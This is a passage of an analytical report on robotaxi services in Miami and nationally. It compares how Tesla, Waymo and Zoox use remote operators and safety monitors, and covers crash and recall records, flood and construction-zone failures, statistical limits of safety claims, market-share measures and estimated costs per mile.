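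Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025 an operator in Austin drove a car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that neither car had a passenger. In May an operator in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end street, and nobody was hurt.

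Tesla's speed limit kept these impacts slow but did not prevent them. Electrek pointed out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however well the operators drove, because the reports cover only crashes. Without the total number of interventions, outsiders cannot calculate how often remote driving ends in a crash.

### Who watches each service in Miami

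Waymo's Miami cars have run without safety drivers since November 2025 and rely on remote assistance. The company told Senator Markey on 17 February 2026 that it had not used remote driving, a statement that covers the first few weeks of public rides in Miami. There seem to be no reports of Waymo sending other cars to follow them there.

For Tesla, the best evidence is Elluswamy's statement that no monitor was aboard. Alvarez reported that Tesla bars riders from the front-left seat, so they cannot act as safety drivers. Teslarati's *Tesla responds to Robotaxi skeptics with a massive move in Austin* describes the Miami service as running without remote supervision too. That is hard to reconcile with the experience of The Road to Autonomy's team, whose cars nearly always needed a call to support before leaving.

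No public report seems to show that Tesla has used following cars or remote driving in Miami. Tesla's rules allow remote driving, so an operator could have moved a stuck car there without anyone outside the company knowing. NHTSA would normally learn of it only if there was a crash.

It is also unclear how closely Tesla watches cars that have not sent a request for help. Tesla told Markey in March that operators connect to a car only when its software assigns them a request, but in April Electrek's *Tesla launches 'Robotaxi' in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* reported that Tesla staff remotely supervised every car in Austin. Tesla still had only three cars in Miami 48 hours after the launch, according to Teslarati, so it could easily have assigned someone to watch each one.

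Remote driving may become more important when the Cybercab joins the Miami service, because an employee can get into a stuck Model Y and drive it away but could not do that with a Cybercab.

Zoox's Toyotas carry a safety driver who can take over at once. The employees, relatives and friends who ride in the Zoox robotaxi have no steering controls, so the vehicle relies on its own software and the tacticians. There seem to be no reports of following cars for either type in Miami.

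### How Tesla removed its monitors in Austin

Tesla opened in Austin in June 2025 with monitors in the passenger seat and tested driverless rides there in December, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). On 22 January 2026, Tesla gave customers their first rides with no monitor in the car. Elluswamy said only "a few" cars would run this way at first and that their share would grow, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

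Musk announced that there was "no safety monitor in the car". The same day, Electrek reported that Tesla had moved the monitor to a car following the robotaxi. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) cited a passenger's video that showed more than one following car.

Musk said on Tesla's earnings call on 28 January that the company had stopped using a following car "maybe yesterday or so". If that is right, Tesla's following cars accompanied customer rides for less than a week. No outside count seems to confirm it.

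Most of the Austin cars kept their monitors for months. Electrek estimated that between 4 and 12 of roughly 80 cars ran without one in March. In April, Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) put the number at about a dozen out of more than 40. By July, Electrek wrote that the unsupervised fleet had shrunk from a peak of about 25 to roughly 14. But the 25 was a cumulative count and the 14 were active cars, so the real decline may have been smaller.

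Reports also differ on where the monitors sat in spring 2026. Reuters put them in the passenger seat, while Axios and Electrek put them behind the wheel. Tesla may have used both seats, as Electrek had indicated in January. In each of the two Austin crashes, a monitor asked for help and a remote operator then took over. Engadget put those monitors behind the wheel, but the passenger seat seems more likely, because someone behind the wheel could presumably have driven the car without help.

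On 22 July, Tesla listed Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as "ramping unsupervised", according to EVwire's *Tesla Q2 2026 earnings results* (2026). Only the Bay Area still had safety drivers throughout, because of California's permit rules. Tesla had already applied the "ramping unsupervised" label to Austin in April, when most cars there still had someone aboard, so the label does not mean that every car in a city is unsupervised.

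### Tesla's first launch without monitors

Tesla opened without monitors in Dallas and Houston on 18 April, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators*. Miami was therefore not the first city where Tesla did so, although The Next Web reported that it was.

Tesla's own statements support Alvarez. Its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the company launched unsupervised rides in both cities in April. Tesla published its first-quarter results on 22 April, so any period with monitors could have lasted at most four days. Videos that Tesla posted with its launch announcement show cars in both cities with nobody in the front seats, according to Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026).

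Electrek's July article said that both cities had started with a supervisor in the car, but gave no source. The claim may come from its report on the April launch. Tesla had not yet given details, so that report said only that the cars "likely" had monitors. The guess was reasonable given how many monitors remained in Austin, but later evidence contradicts it.

Miami was the third city where Tesla launched robotaxis without monitors, and the first outside Texas. By July the company had about two and a half months of experience with such launches, though with very few cars.

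### What a monitor costs

A company that puts an employee in a robotaxi still has to pay for labor, as an ordinary taxi company does. If a monitor costs $25 an hour and the car completes two trips an hour, the monitor adds $12.50 to the cost of each trip. Alvarez reported that one early Tesla ride in Dallas cost the passenger $6.15, which would cover about half of that amount.

Remote staff are much cheaper if each can serve many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles with about 70 agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. Together, those agents work about 11,800 hours a week. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides in that time, so each ride takes an average of less than two minutes of an agent's time, or about 75 cents at $25 an hour. Lower wages in the Philippines probably reduce the real cost. The estimate excludes the crews who collect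 stuck cars.

Tesla has not disclosed the figures needed for the same calculation. If one remote employee watches each car, Tesla has moved the monitor from the car to an office without saving much on wages. A following car costs even more because it needs a driver and a second vehicle, so it makes sense only as a temporary step.

### Why an empty seat does not prove safety

Removing the monitor is a sign of Tesla's confidence because the monitor is its best chance to prevent a crash the software is about to cause. A serious injury could lead to lawsuits, a federal investigation and a suspended service. Tesla would be unlikely to take that risk if its own tests showed frequent dangerous mistakes.

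But Tesla also gains from looking confident. Reuters wrote that much of the company's $1.6 trillion market value depended on investors' belief in a vast robotaxi fleet. Tesla gave its first rides without monitors six days before an earnings call in January, and opened in Dallas and Houston four days before its next results. It opened in Orlando and Tampa the day before Elluswamy spoke on the July call. The timing suggests that engineering was not the only consideration, though it doesn't show that the cars were unready.

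A company can also limit its risk without improving the software, such as by running two cars in a small zone, stopping service in storms and having staff watch remotely. These precautions are sensible, but they make the decision to remove the monitor weaker evidence that the software could safely run hundreds of cars.

Driving without a monitor eventually produces useful evidence, because nobody aboard can intervene. By late July, Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. "Notable" presumably excludes minor collisions such as the one with the tree stump in Houston.

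Even if that record is accurate, it is short. If notable incidents happened once every 127,000 miles on average, Tesla would still have about a 5% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. The mileage provides almost no evidence about deaths, which are far rarer.

Tesla could provide stronger evidence from the months when monitors were aboard. It could publish how often they stopped a car in Austin, and use simulations to estimate how many of those cars would otherwise have crashed. Waymo could do the same for the safety drivers who spent most of 2025 in its Miami cars.

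## Crashes, recalls and failures on the road

Waymo's cars have repeatedly blocked traffic in Miami, and at least two crashes involving a Waymo there in 2026 sent someone to the hospital. Waymo says its car was stopped both times. In the cities where it has driven most, Waymo has far fewer injury crashes per mile on surface streets than human drivers do. But its cars have driven into flooded roads and closed highway construction zones, and it stopped carrying passengers on highways twice in 2026. Tesla and Zoox have not published the data needed for a similar comparison.

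### Stalled cars in Miami

In early January 2026, about two weeks before public rides began, a Waymo stopped in the middle of the Venetian Causeway and held up at least a dozen cars. Miami New Times' *Robotaxi Causes Traffic Jam in Miami Beach* describes a video of bystanders walking up to the car and finding nobody in the driver's seat. Roberto J. Gonzalez, a Miami-Dade commissioner, wrote that Waymo had to stop its cars from freezing in traffic "before any deployment", but the county had no power to delay the launch.

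Within the next two months, a rider described a worse case on Reddit, who had ordered a Waymo from the Frost Museum of Science to the Design District, a trip of less than four miles. Construction had closed Biscayne Boulevard, so the car headed for the MacArthur Causeway, reached the edge of its geofence and stopped diagonally across the on-ramp. Support staff got it to move a little, but it stopped again at the boundary.

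A rider was stuck on Miami's MacArthur Causeway for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around the Waymo. According to Miami New Times' *Self-Driving Waymo Traps Rider on Miami’s MacArthur Causeway*, Waymo's support staff wanted the Highway Patrol to drive the car away, but the state's roadside helpers told them that officers would not come. A Waymo technician at the scene would not move the car either, and a tow truck took it away.

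The details come from the rider, but Waymo conceded that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence". It said it had trained more than 1,400 first responders in Miami and Miami Beach. Waymo began serving Miami Beach in March, which should have removed that boundary, but a detour could still take a car to another edge of the service zone.

In the summer, two Waymos faced each other at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road in Miami Beach, and neither moved while traffic built up behind one of them. The standoff ended when one car turned right, according to Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*. That article places the January stall on the MacArthur Causeway, but the newspaper's original report and the Miami Herald both put it on the Venetian Causeway.

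### Two injury crashes in Miami

One evening in July, a Waymo in Miami Beach slowed to a stop as a car pulled out from the opposite curb. The car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to the hospital with serious injuries. This account comes from Waymo's own report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

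On 22 November, a Waymo and a Miami police cruiser collided in Little Havana. Waymo said its car was waiting at a traffic light when another vehicle hit the cruiser and pushed it into the Waymo. The Waymo's airbags went off, and one person from the car went to the hospital. Police were still investigating the cause, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Miami police cruiser collided in Little Havana*.

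If these accounts are right, a human driver in the Waymo's place could hardly have prevented either crash. Both still belong in the statistics, because deciding fault in every crash would depend too much on judgment.

The stalls and crashes described here all involve Waymo, but Waymo has had many more cars on Miami's streets than its rivals, so a simple count of incidents would make it look the most dangerous.

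### How Waymo calculates its safety claim

In March 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that its cars had been in 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. The analysis covered more than 170 million miles driven without a human driver.

To count crashes with serious or fatal injuries, Waymo starts with the crashes it must report to NHTSA. When a report alleges such an injury, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. It counts injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault. Waymo would therefore count the July crash in Miami Beach if police recorded the cyclist's injuries as incapacitating.

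The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, while a human driver hitting a Waymo adds one to Waymo's total. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are by this measure.

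Waymo has since extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and the reduction in serious-injury crashes is now 95%. At the human benchmark of 0.21 vehicles in such crashes per million miles, about 58 vehicles would have been involved over the same distance, compared with about three for Waymo. With so few events, chance affects the percentage, but even nine would have meant a reduction of roughly 85%.

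Reductions are smaller for less serious crashes. Waymo had 82% fewer crashes than human drivers in which an airbag went off, and 82% fewer with any reported injury, which is a five- to sixfold reduction. The Miami Herald reported in May that Waymo had 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions, but that figure fits only the serious ones.

The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo has applied the same method to its newer data, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage to check the results.

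### What outsiders found

Waymo's own researchers did most of this analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a source who agreed that it would be more credible from someone else, "but no one else has picked up the baton".

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) in July 2026. The researchers read written accounts of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This removes many scrapes that a robotaxi company must report but an ordinary driver would not. Only 22% of the crashes they examined were, or might have been, serious enough for a police report.

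Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is very close to the company's own figure.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so that result may be due to chance. Because results varied by city, Waymo's average may not hold in a new one such as Miami.

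Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Rear-end collisions make up about half of the injury crashes in Waymo's newest data. A car that stops unexpectedly on a Miami causeway could lead to more of these collisions.

### How well the criticisms hold up

Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that this can lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Empty driving probably explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

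Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not apply the adjustment to its figure for serious injuries.

A stricter comparison would exclude drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo has no mileage data for sober drivers, but it has compared its insurance claims with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, it had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of those cars, so older cars cannot explain the gap.

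Waymo's safety statistics can also miss crashes caused by its stalled cars, because Waymo leaves out those in which nothing touched its vehicle. It does this to match the way police count vehicles. If two of the drivers who swerved around the Waymo on the MacArthur ramp had hit each other, the statistics would not have included that crash.

The data cannot yet show whether Waymo prevents deaths. When the company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the wait would be much shorter, but the company agrees that it has not yet driven enough miles to produce a statistically meaningful result on deaths.

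A November crash in Phoenix involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026). The crash is too recent to appear in Waymo's published data. Waymo counts each vehicle separately, so the crash could add two to its total. The reduction would then be about 91%, even with no additional miles.

The biggest gap in Waymo's safety statistics is highways, which are excluded because its cars have driven relatively few miles on them. Some of Waymo's most serious failures of 2026 happened on highways.

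### Waymos in floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA found that Waymo's cars might do the same on other fast roads and could lose control.

That same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, excluding more situations in which they might meet a flooded high-speed road. In early May it recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth-generation system, the one on Miami's Jaguars. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that regulators estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the fault.

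Waymo carries out a recall like this by changing the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive, without sending them back to a factory. NHTSA keeps a public record of the defect.

Despite the April restrictions, Waymos ran into floodwater in Atlanta on 20 May, and one of them needed recovery. Waymo, which was still working on a permanent fix, suspended service in the city. It also paused operations in parts of Texas and Tennessee after flash floods.

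The car in April had detected the water, so its sensors were not the main problem. Its software wrongly treated the road as passable. Cameras and lidar can show the surface of a flood, but a car may have no direct way to measure the depth of muddy water ahead.

### Closed construction zones

Waymo's cars also entered highway construction zones that were closed to traffic. Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* cites federal records of 13 cases, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs. In some of the Bay Area cases, the software prioritized avoiding another hazard and took the car into a closed lane.

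In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) reported a passenger's post that a Waymo had "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. As of late July, Barmann knew of no deaths or injuries from Waymo's highway problems.

Waymo suspended highway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami on 19 May. In June it filed its sixth recall, covering about 4,000 vehicles. Earlier recalls dealt with stopped school buses, towed vehicles, and low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles.

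Waymo said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but that figure includes zones on ordinary streets. Waymo has not said how many closed highway zones its cars encountered, so the 13 failures can't be converted into a failure rate for those zones. A car that enters a closed zone can hit workers who have no reason to expect traffic.

On 29 July, Waymo began returning to highways, starting in Phoenix, with software that it said was better at recognizing construction zones and planning routes around them. Highway rides in Miami apparently resumed within the next three months, because ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) lists Miami among the five markets that had them before the next suspension.

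The new software did not prevent another failure. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

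California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its system can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company said the recent construction-zone incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

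Waymo suspended highway rides in all its markets, including Miami, the same day. California's order does not apply in Florida, so Waymo's suspension there was voluntary. The company kept testing on highways with employees at the wheel, but by 17 November it had not said when highway rides would resume for passengers. Miami riders in December may still face slower trips on surface streets, and can check the route in the app.

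Waymo was right to stop everywhere, since its cars use similar software in every city. But it had already tried once to fix the same problem, so its next assurance is harder to accept without outside evidence.

### Heavy rain and hurricanes

Miami is flat and close to sea level, so heavy summer rain can overwhelm the drains, and the highest autumn tides can push seawater into low streets even in dry weather. About a foot of moving water can carry away a small car. A robotaxi that drives well on wet roads may still be unsafe if it cannot tell a shallow puddle from a flooded underpass.

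Waymo's main protection in storms is to avoid dangerous roads and suspend service, as it apparently did during July's lightning storm in Miami. A sudden cloudburst leaves less time to react, and cars already carrying passengers have to find a safe place to let them out.

NHTSA can attach conditions to Zoox's authorizations for paid rides, similar to the 2025 exemption's ban on driving in heavy rain or on flooded roads.

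FSD v15 may help Tesla if it avoids deep water as promised, but Waymo's experience in April shows that a robotaxi must do more than detect water. Tesla may also stop service in some storms, judging by a Miami cancellation that The Road to Autonomy's team blamed on lightning.

Forecasters usually see a hurricane coming days ahead, so a company can bring its cars in before the wind and water rise. It has to check for flooded streets, fallen trees and dead traffic lights before it resumes service. Residents without a car may not be able to evacuate by robotaxi, because the companies have good reason to stop service just when demand is highest.

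Stuck robotaxis can add to an emergency at large events. Barmann wrote that disabled Waymos probably contributed to severe congestion in San Francisco on 4 July. Representative Kevin Mullin has since proposed federal standards for how robotaxi companies communicate with first responders and local officials in emergencies. These standards would matter more in Miami than in many other places because Florida bars its cities from making their own robotaxi rules.

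### The claim that Tesla crashes four times as often

In July, Electrek wrote that "independent analysis" had put Tesla's crash rate at roughly four times that of the average human driver. The article did not name the analysts or give the number of crashes or miles, so the estimate is hard to check.

Most of Tesla's Austin cars still had monitors in the spring, so the estimate probably reflects the software with an employee ready to stop the car. If monitors prevented some crashes, the cars would have crashed more often with the software alone.

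The estimate could also make Tesla look worse than it is if it compared all of Tesla's reported crashes, including minor scrapes, with police-reported human crashes. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS study, counting only those crashes would lower a rate four times the human one to about 0.9 times.

Comparing Tesla's crash rate with the rate of human crashes, rather than the rate of vehicles involved in them, would also exaggerate the difference. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make Tesla's rate look about 1.7 times as high, relative to human drivers, as using the higher one.

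The fourfold estimate is too poorly documented to show that Tesla's robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, but it is a reason to ask Tesla for better data. Tesla could settle much of the argument by publishing its mileage in each city, with and without monitors, and the written account of every crash.

Tesla's clean record over its first 380,000 unsupervised miles does not show whether its robotaxis are safer than human drivers. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, about one driver in five would cover that distance without a police-reported crash.

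### Zoox's short record

IIHS found ten Zoox crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police. It could not calculate a crash rate because Zoox did not provide its mileage. Zoox's robotaxis have since driven about 3 million miles, but dividing the ten crashes by that number would be misleading because they come from different periods. The ten crashes may also involve Zoox's Toyota test cars.

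Zoox's smoke recall in July was much smaller than Waymo's flood recall, mostly because Zoox has a smaller fleet and each company recalls every car that runs the faulty software.

### What the Miami record can establish

A company with no serious crashes in a city may be safe or may not have driven far enough to have one. If crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, the 95% upper limit on its rate is therefore about 3/*n* per mile.

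If Zoox's robotaxis had no serious-injury crashes in their 3 million miles, their true rate of such crashes could still be as high as one per million miles. Human drivers have them at about a fifth of that rate in the cities that Waymo studied, so a record of no crashes would not show that Zoox was as safe as human drivers.

Waymo does not include Miami in its published mileage, but its national figures allow a rough estimate. Its roughly 3,000 cars drive just over 4 million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. At that rate, 100 cars in Miami would have driven about 3 million miles from the January opening to the end of June, and about 6 million by the end of November.

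The table uses the human rates in Waymo's newest data and a death rate of about one per 100 million miles. Miami's human drivers may have different rates.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers in 6 million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 23 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 10 | 1.9 million |
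| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 1.3 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.01 | 0.06 | 300 million |

Waymo's six million miles in Miami are too few to judge its rate of serious-injury crashes. Human drivers would have about a 28% chance of driving that far without one. If the July crash with the cyclist counts as a serious-injury crash, Waymo would need about 23 million miles with no others before its Miami record alone showed a lower rate than the human benchmark.

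Ordinary injury crashes are common enough to allow a more informative comparison. At Waymo's average rate in other cities, its Miami cars would have had about four in 6 million miles, while human drivers would have had 23. A difference that large would almost never occur by chance. Waymo may therefore already have enough data to show whether its cars cause fewer injuries in Miami, but it would need to publish its mileage there and compare its crash rate with that of local human drivers.

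Tesla's early record in Miami is too short to show much about safety. Three cars driving 190 miles a day each would have covered about 16,000 miles by the end of July. A driver with ten times the human rate of injury crashes would still, more likely than not, have driven that far without one.

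## How Miami compares with the national market

Miami is a mid-sized market for Waymo, with more than 200 of its roughly 3,800 cars in September 2026. Tesla had two or three cars there in early July. Nationwide that month, Waymo's cars drove more miles in a day than Tesla's had ever driven without an employee aboard. Tesla has since grown quickly, but mostly in Austin.

### Rides, miles and cars

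The table gives the figures closest to July 2026, followed by newer ones where they exist.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, July | 11 cities | 7 metro areas | Las Vegas, and San Francisco by invitation |
| Public service, latest | At least 14 cities | At least 8 cities | Also launched in Santa Monica in November |
| Fleet, mid-2026 | About 3,500 | Dozens | Just over 100 built |
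| Fleet, latest | At least 3,800 (September) | 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas, plus Model Ys (November) | No newer figure |
| Rides | About 500,000 a week | Not disclosed | Nearly 1 million riders in total |
| Driverless miles in total | 271 million (end of June) | 380,000 (22 July), nearly 2 million (end of September) | More than 3 million (early August) |
| Fares | Paid | Paid | Free until 10 August, then paid in Las Vegas |

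Waymo's figure of 500,000 weekly rides dates from March, when the company said it had doubled its rides in less than a year, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) gave the same number in June and put the fleet at 3,500 cars. That works out to about 20 rides per car per day.

Waymo began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It opened San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio to everyone on 14 October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it announced nearly 250 more square miles in five markets, which is larger than its whole Miami zone (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The five markets included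 Orlando but not Miami.

Tesla's totals need more care because they combine rides with and without an employee in the car. CTV News (2026) reported that paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis by 22 July, but only 380,000 of those miles were without an employee. Tesla's seven areas at that point included the Bay Area, where every car had a driver.

Driverless mileage then rose sharply. As of late October, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, compared with Waymo's average of 3.9 million a week from April to June (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Both numbers come from the companies' own reports, which Robotaxi Tracker collects. Tesla now publishes its mileage weekly, so outsiders have at least part of the data they need to calculate a crash rate.

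Tesla does not publish its ride count. If its cars drove empty as often as Waymo's do in California, and its trips were as long, 558,000 miles would correspond to about 68,000 rides.

Kothari reported on 2 December that Tesla's robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. If all those miles were driverless, the robotaxis must have averaged almost 900,000 a week since the end of September. That is possible at Tesla's recent rate of growth, but the total may also include rides with an employee aboard.

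Zoox counts riders, and its vehicle seats four, so a family of four presumably counts as four riders. Even if every rider had traveled alone, Zoox's total by August would equal about two weeks of Waymo's rides.

### What the market-share figures measure

CleanTechnica wrote in July that Zoox was second in the American robotaxi market, apparently based on Apptopia's (2026) estimates of mobile app use. Among the three companies' monthly app users, Waymo's share fell from about 79% in January to 69% in June, while Zoox's rose from 15% to 25%. Tesla had the remaining 6% or so in both months, so Zoox was already ahead of Tesla in January.

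Apptopia's figures count app users, not rides, spending or cars. A tourist who opens the Zoox app once in Las Vegas counts as much as someone who takes a Waymo to work every day. Zoox's rides were also free in the first half of the year, which must have attracted people who were just curious. Tesla's app gained users after the April launches in Dallas and Houston, then lost more than a fifth of them in June.

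In July, Zoox also ranked second by driverless miles, with about eight times Tesla's total. Tesla has probably overtaken it since. If a hundred Zoox vehicles each drove as far per day as Waymo's cars do, they would cover about 110,000 miles a week, a fifth of what Tesla covered in its best week in October.

Measuring by spending gives different results because it excludes free rides. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports estimates by the research firm YipitData that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. The article's headline puts Waymo's share as high as 19%. Sacra's analyst report, *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, gives Waymo about 25% of the San Francisco market and Uber 55%. The two San Francisco estimates may cover different periods or areas. Neither source seems to have a figure for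 Miami.

The Road to Autonomy's index, which Axios described in June, scores companies on driverless operations, scale, revenue and three other factors. Waymo ranked first, followed by Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, all from China. Tesla came fifth, ahead of Zoox. The index gives heavy weight to driverless service that earns money, and Zoox did not yet charge fares.

Who is second therefore depends on the measure and the month. Waymo comes first on all of them.

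### Buying cars, building cars and running depots

Waymo buys vehicles from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai, adds its own driving system, and has partners such as Moove run its depots. It does not need a car factory, but it must pay its suppliers' prices and share some of each ride's revenue with its contractors.

Tesla makes the car, the software and the app. It already had the factories, and its *Q2 2026 Update* lists installed capacity in Texas for more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, though Tesla warns that installed capacity is not the same as current production (Tesla, 2026). Tesla can also either sell a Model Y or use it as a taxi, so a slow year for robotaxis does not leave its factories idle.

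The Cybercab carries more legal risk than the Model Y because it has no pedals or steering wheel. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, according to an October report. Tesla asked for more time and got 30 days, until 30 October. If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla could have a large fleet of Cybercabs that it cannot use, while its Model Ys would be unaffected.

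Zoox designs and builds its own vehicle and runs the depots and the app. Axios reported that this could eventually bring higher profits but gives the company more to get right. Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder, expects it to spend "double-digit billions" of dollars. A $10 billion investment would come to $1 million per vehicle if Zoox built 10,000 vehicles and $100,000 per vehicle if it built 100,000, so the plan makes sense only with a very large fleet.

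### What it costs to carry a rider one mile

A robotaxi costs money every day whether or not anyone rides in it. The cost of each mile with a rider aboard is roughly:

*C* = [(*V*/*T* + *D*)/*m* + *e*] / *p*

Here *V* is the price of the vehicle and *T* is the number of days it stays in service. *D* is the daily cost of cleaning, parking and remote staff, and *m* is the number of miles the car drives in a day. *e* is the cost per mile of electricity, tires and repairs, and *p* is the share of miles driven with a rider aboard. Empty driving lowers *p* and raises the cost of each mile with a rider.

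The companies do not publish most of these numbers. If a car costs $100,000 with its sensors and lasts five years, that is about $55 a day. Waymo has one remote agent for every 43 cars, which adds about $14 a day per car if agents earn $25 an hour. Cleaning, charging staff and parking are assumed to add another $40 a day, and electricity, tires and repairs 15 cents a mile.

Two of the inputs are better known. Waymo's mileage and fleet size imply that its cars averaged about 160 miles a day in the spring. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 52% of Waymo's miles in California carried a rider in the third quarter. With these numbers, the estimated cost of a mile with a rider is about $1.60, excluding insurance, taxes and engineers' salaries.

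A 4.25-mile trip, the average for Waymo in California, would then cost Waymo about $6.80. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* (2026) estimated Waymo's annualized revenue at $355 million in February, or roughly $14 a ride, which would leave about half the fare after that cost. Sacra's estimate for San Francisco is higher, at 63%, but may not count the same costs.

With a $30,000 car, about the top of the range Sacra gives for Chinese robotaxis, the cost at the same 160 miles a day falls to $1.13. The cheaper car keeps its advantage unless it drives fewer than about 103 miles a day, 36% less than the expensive one. A company with cheap cars can therefore tolerate a lot of idle time.

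If the cheaper car needed one remote employee for every ten cars, the extra wages would cancel the saving on the vehicle. Wages would rise from $14 to $60 per car per day, and a mile with a rider would cost $1.68. Tesla has not disclosed its ratio of remote employees to cars, so its rides may not cost less to provide, even though its hardware is cheaper.

In California, the share of Waymo's miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9% between the second and third quarters. In this example, that increase adds about 18 cents to the cost of each mile with a rider. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas.

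Miami may be expensive for Waymo while its cars stay off the highways, because slow trips reduce the miles each car can drive. A $100,000 car driven 100 miles a day would cost $2.38 for each mile with a rider.

### Targets and results

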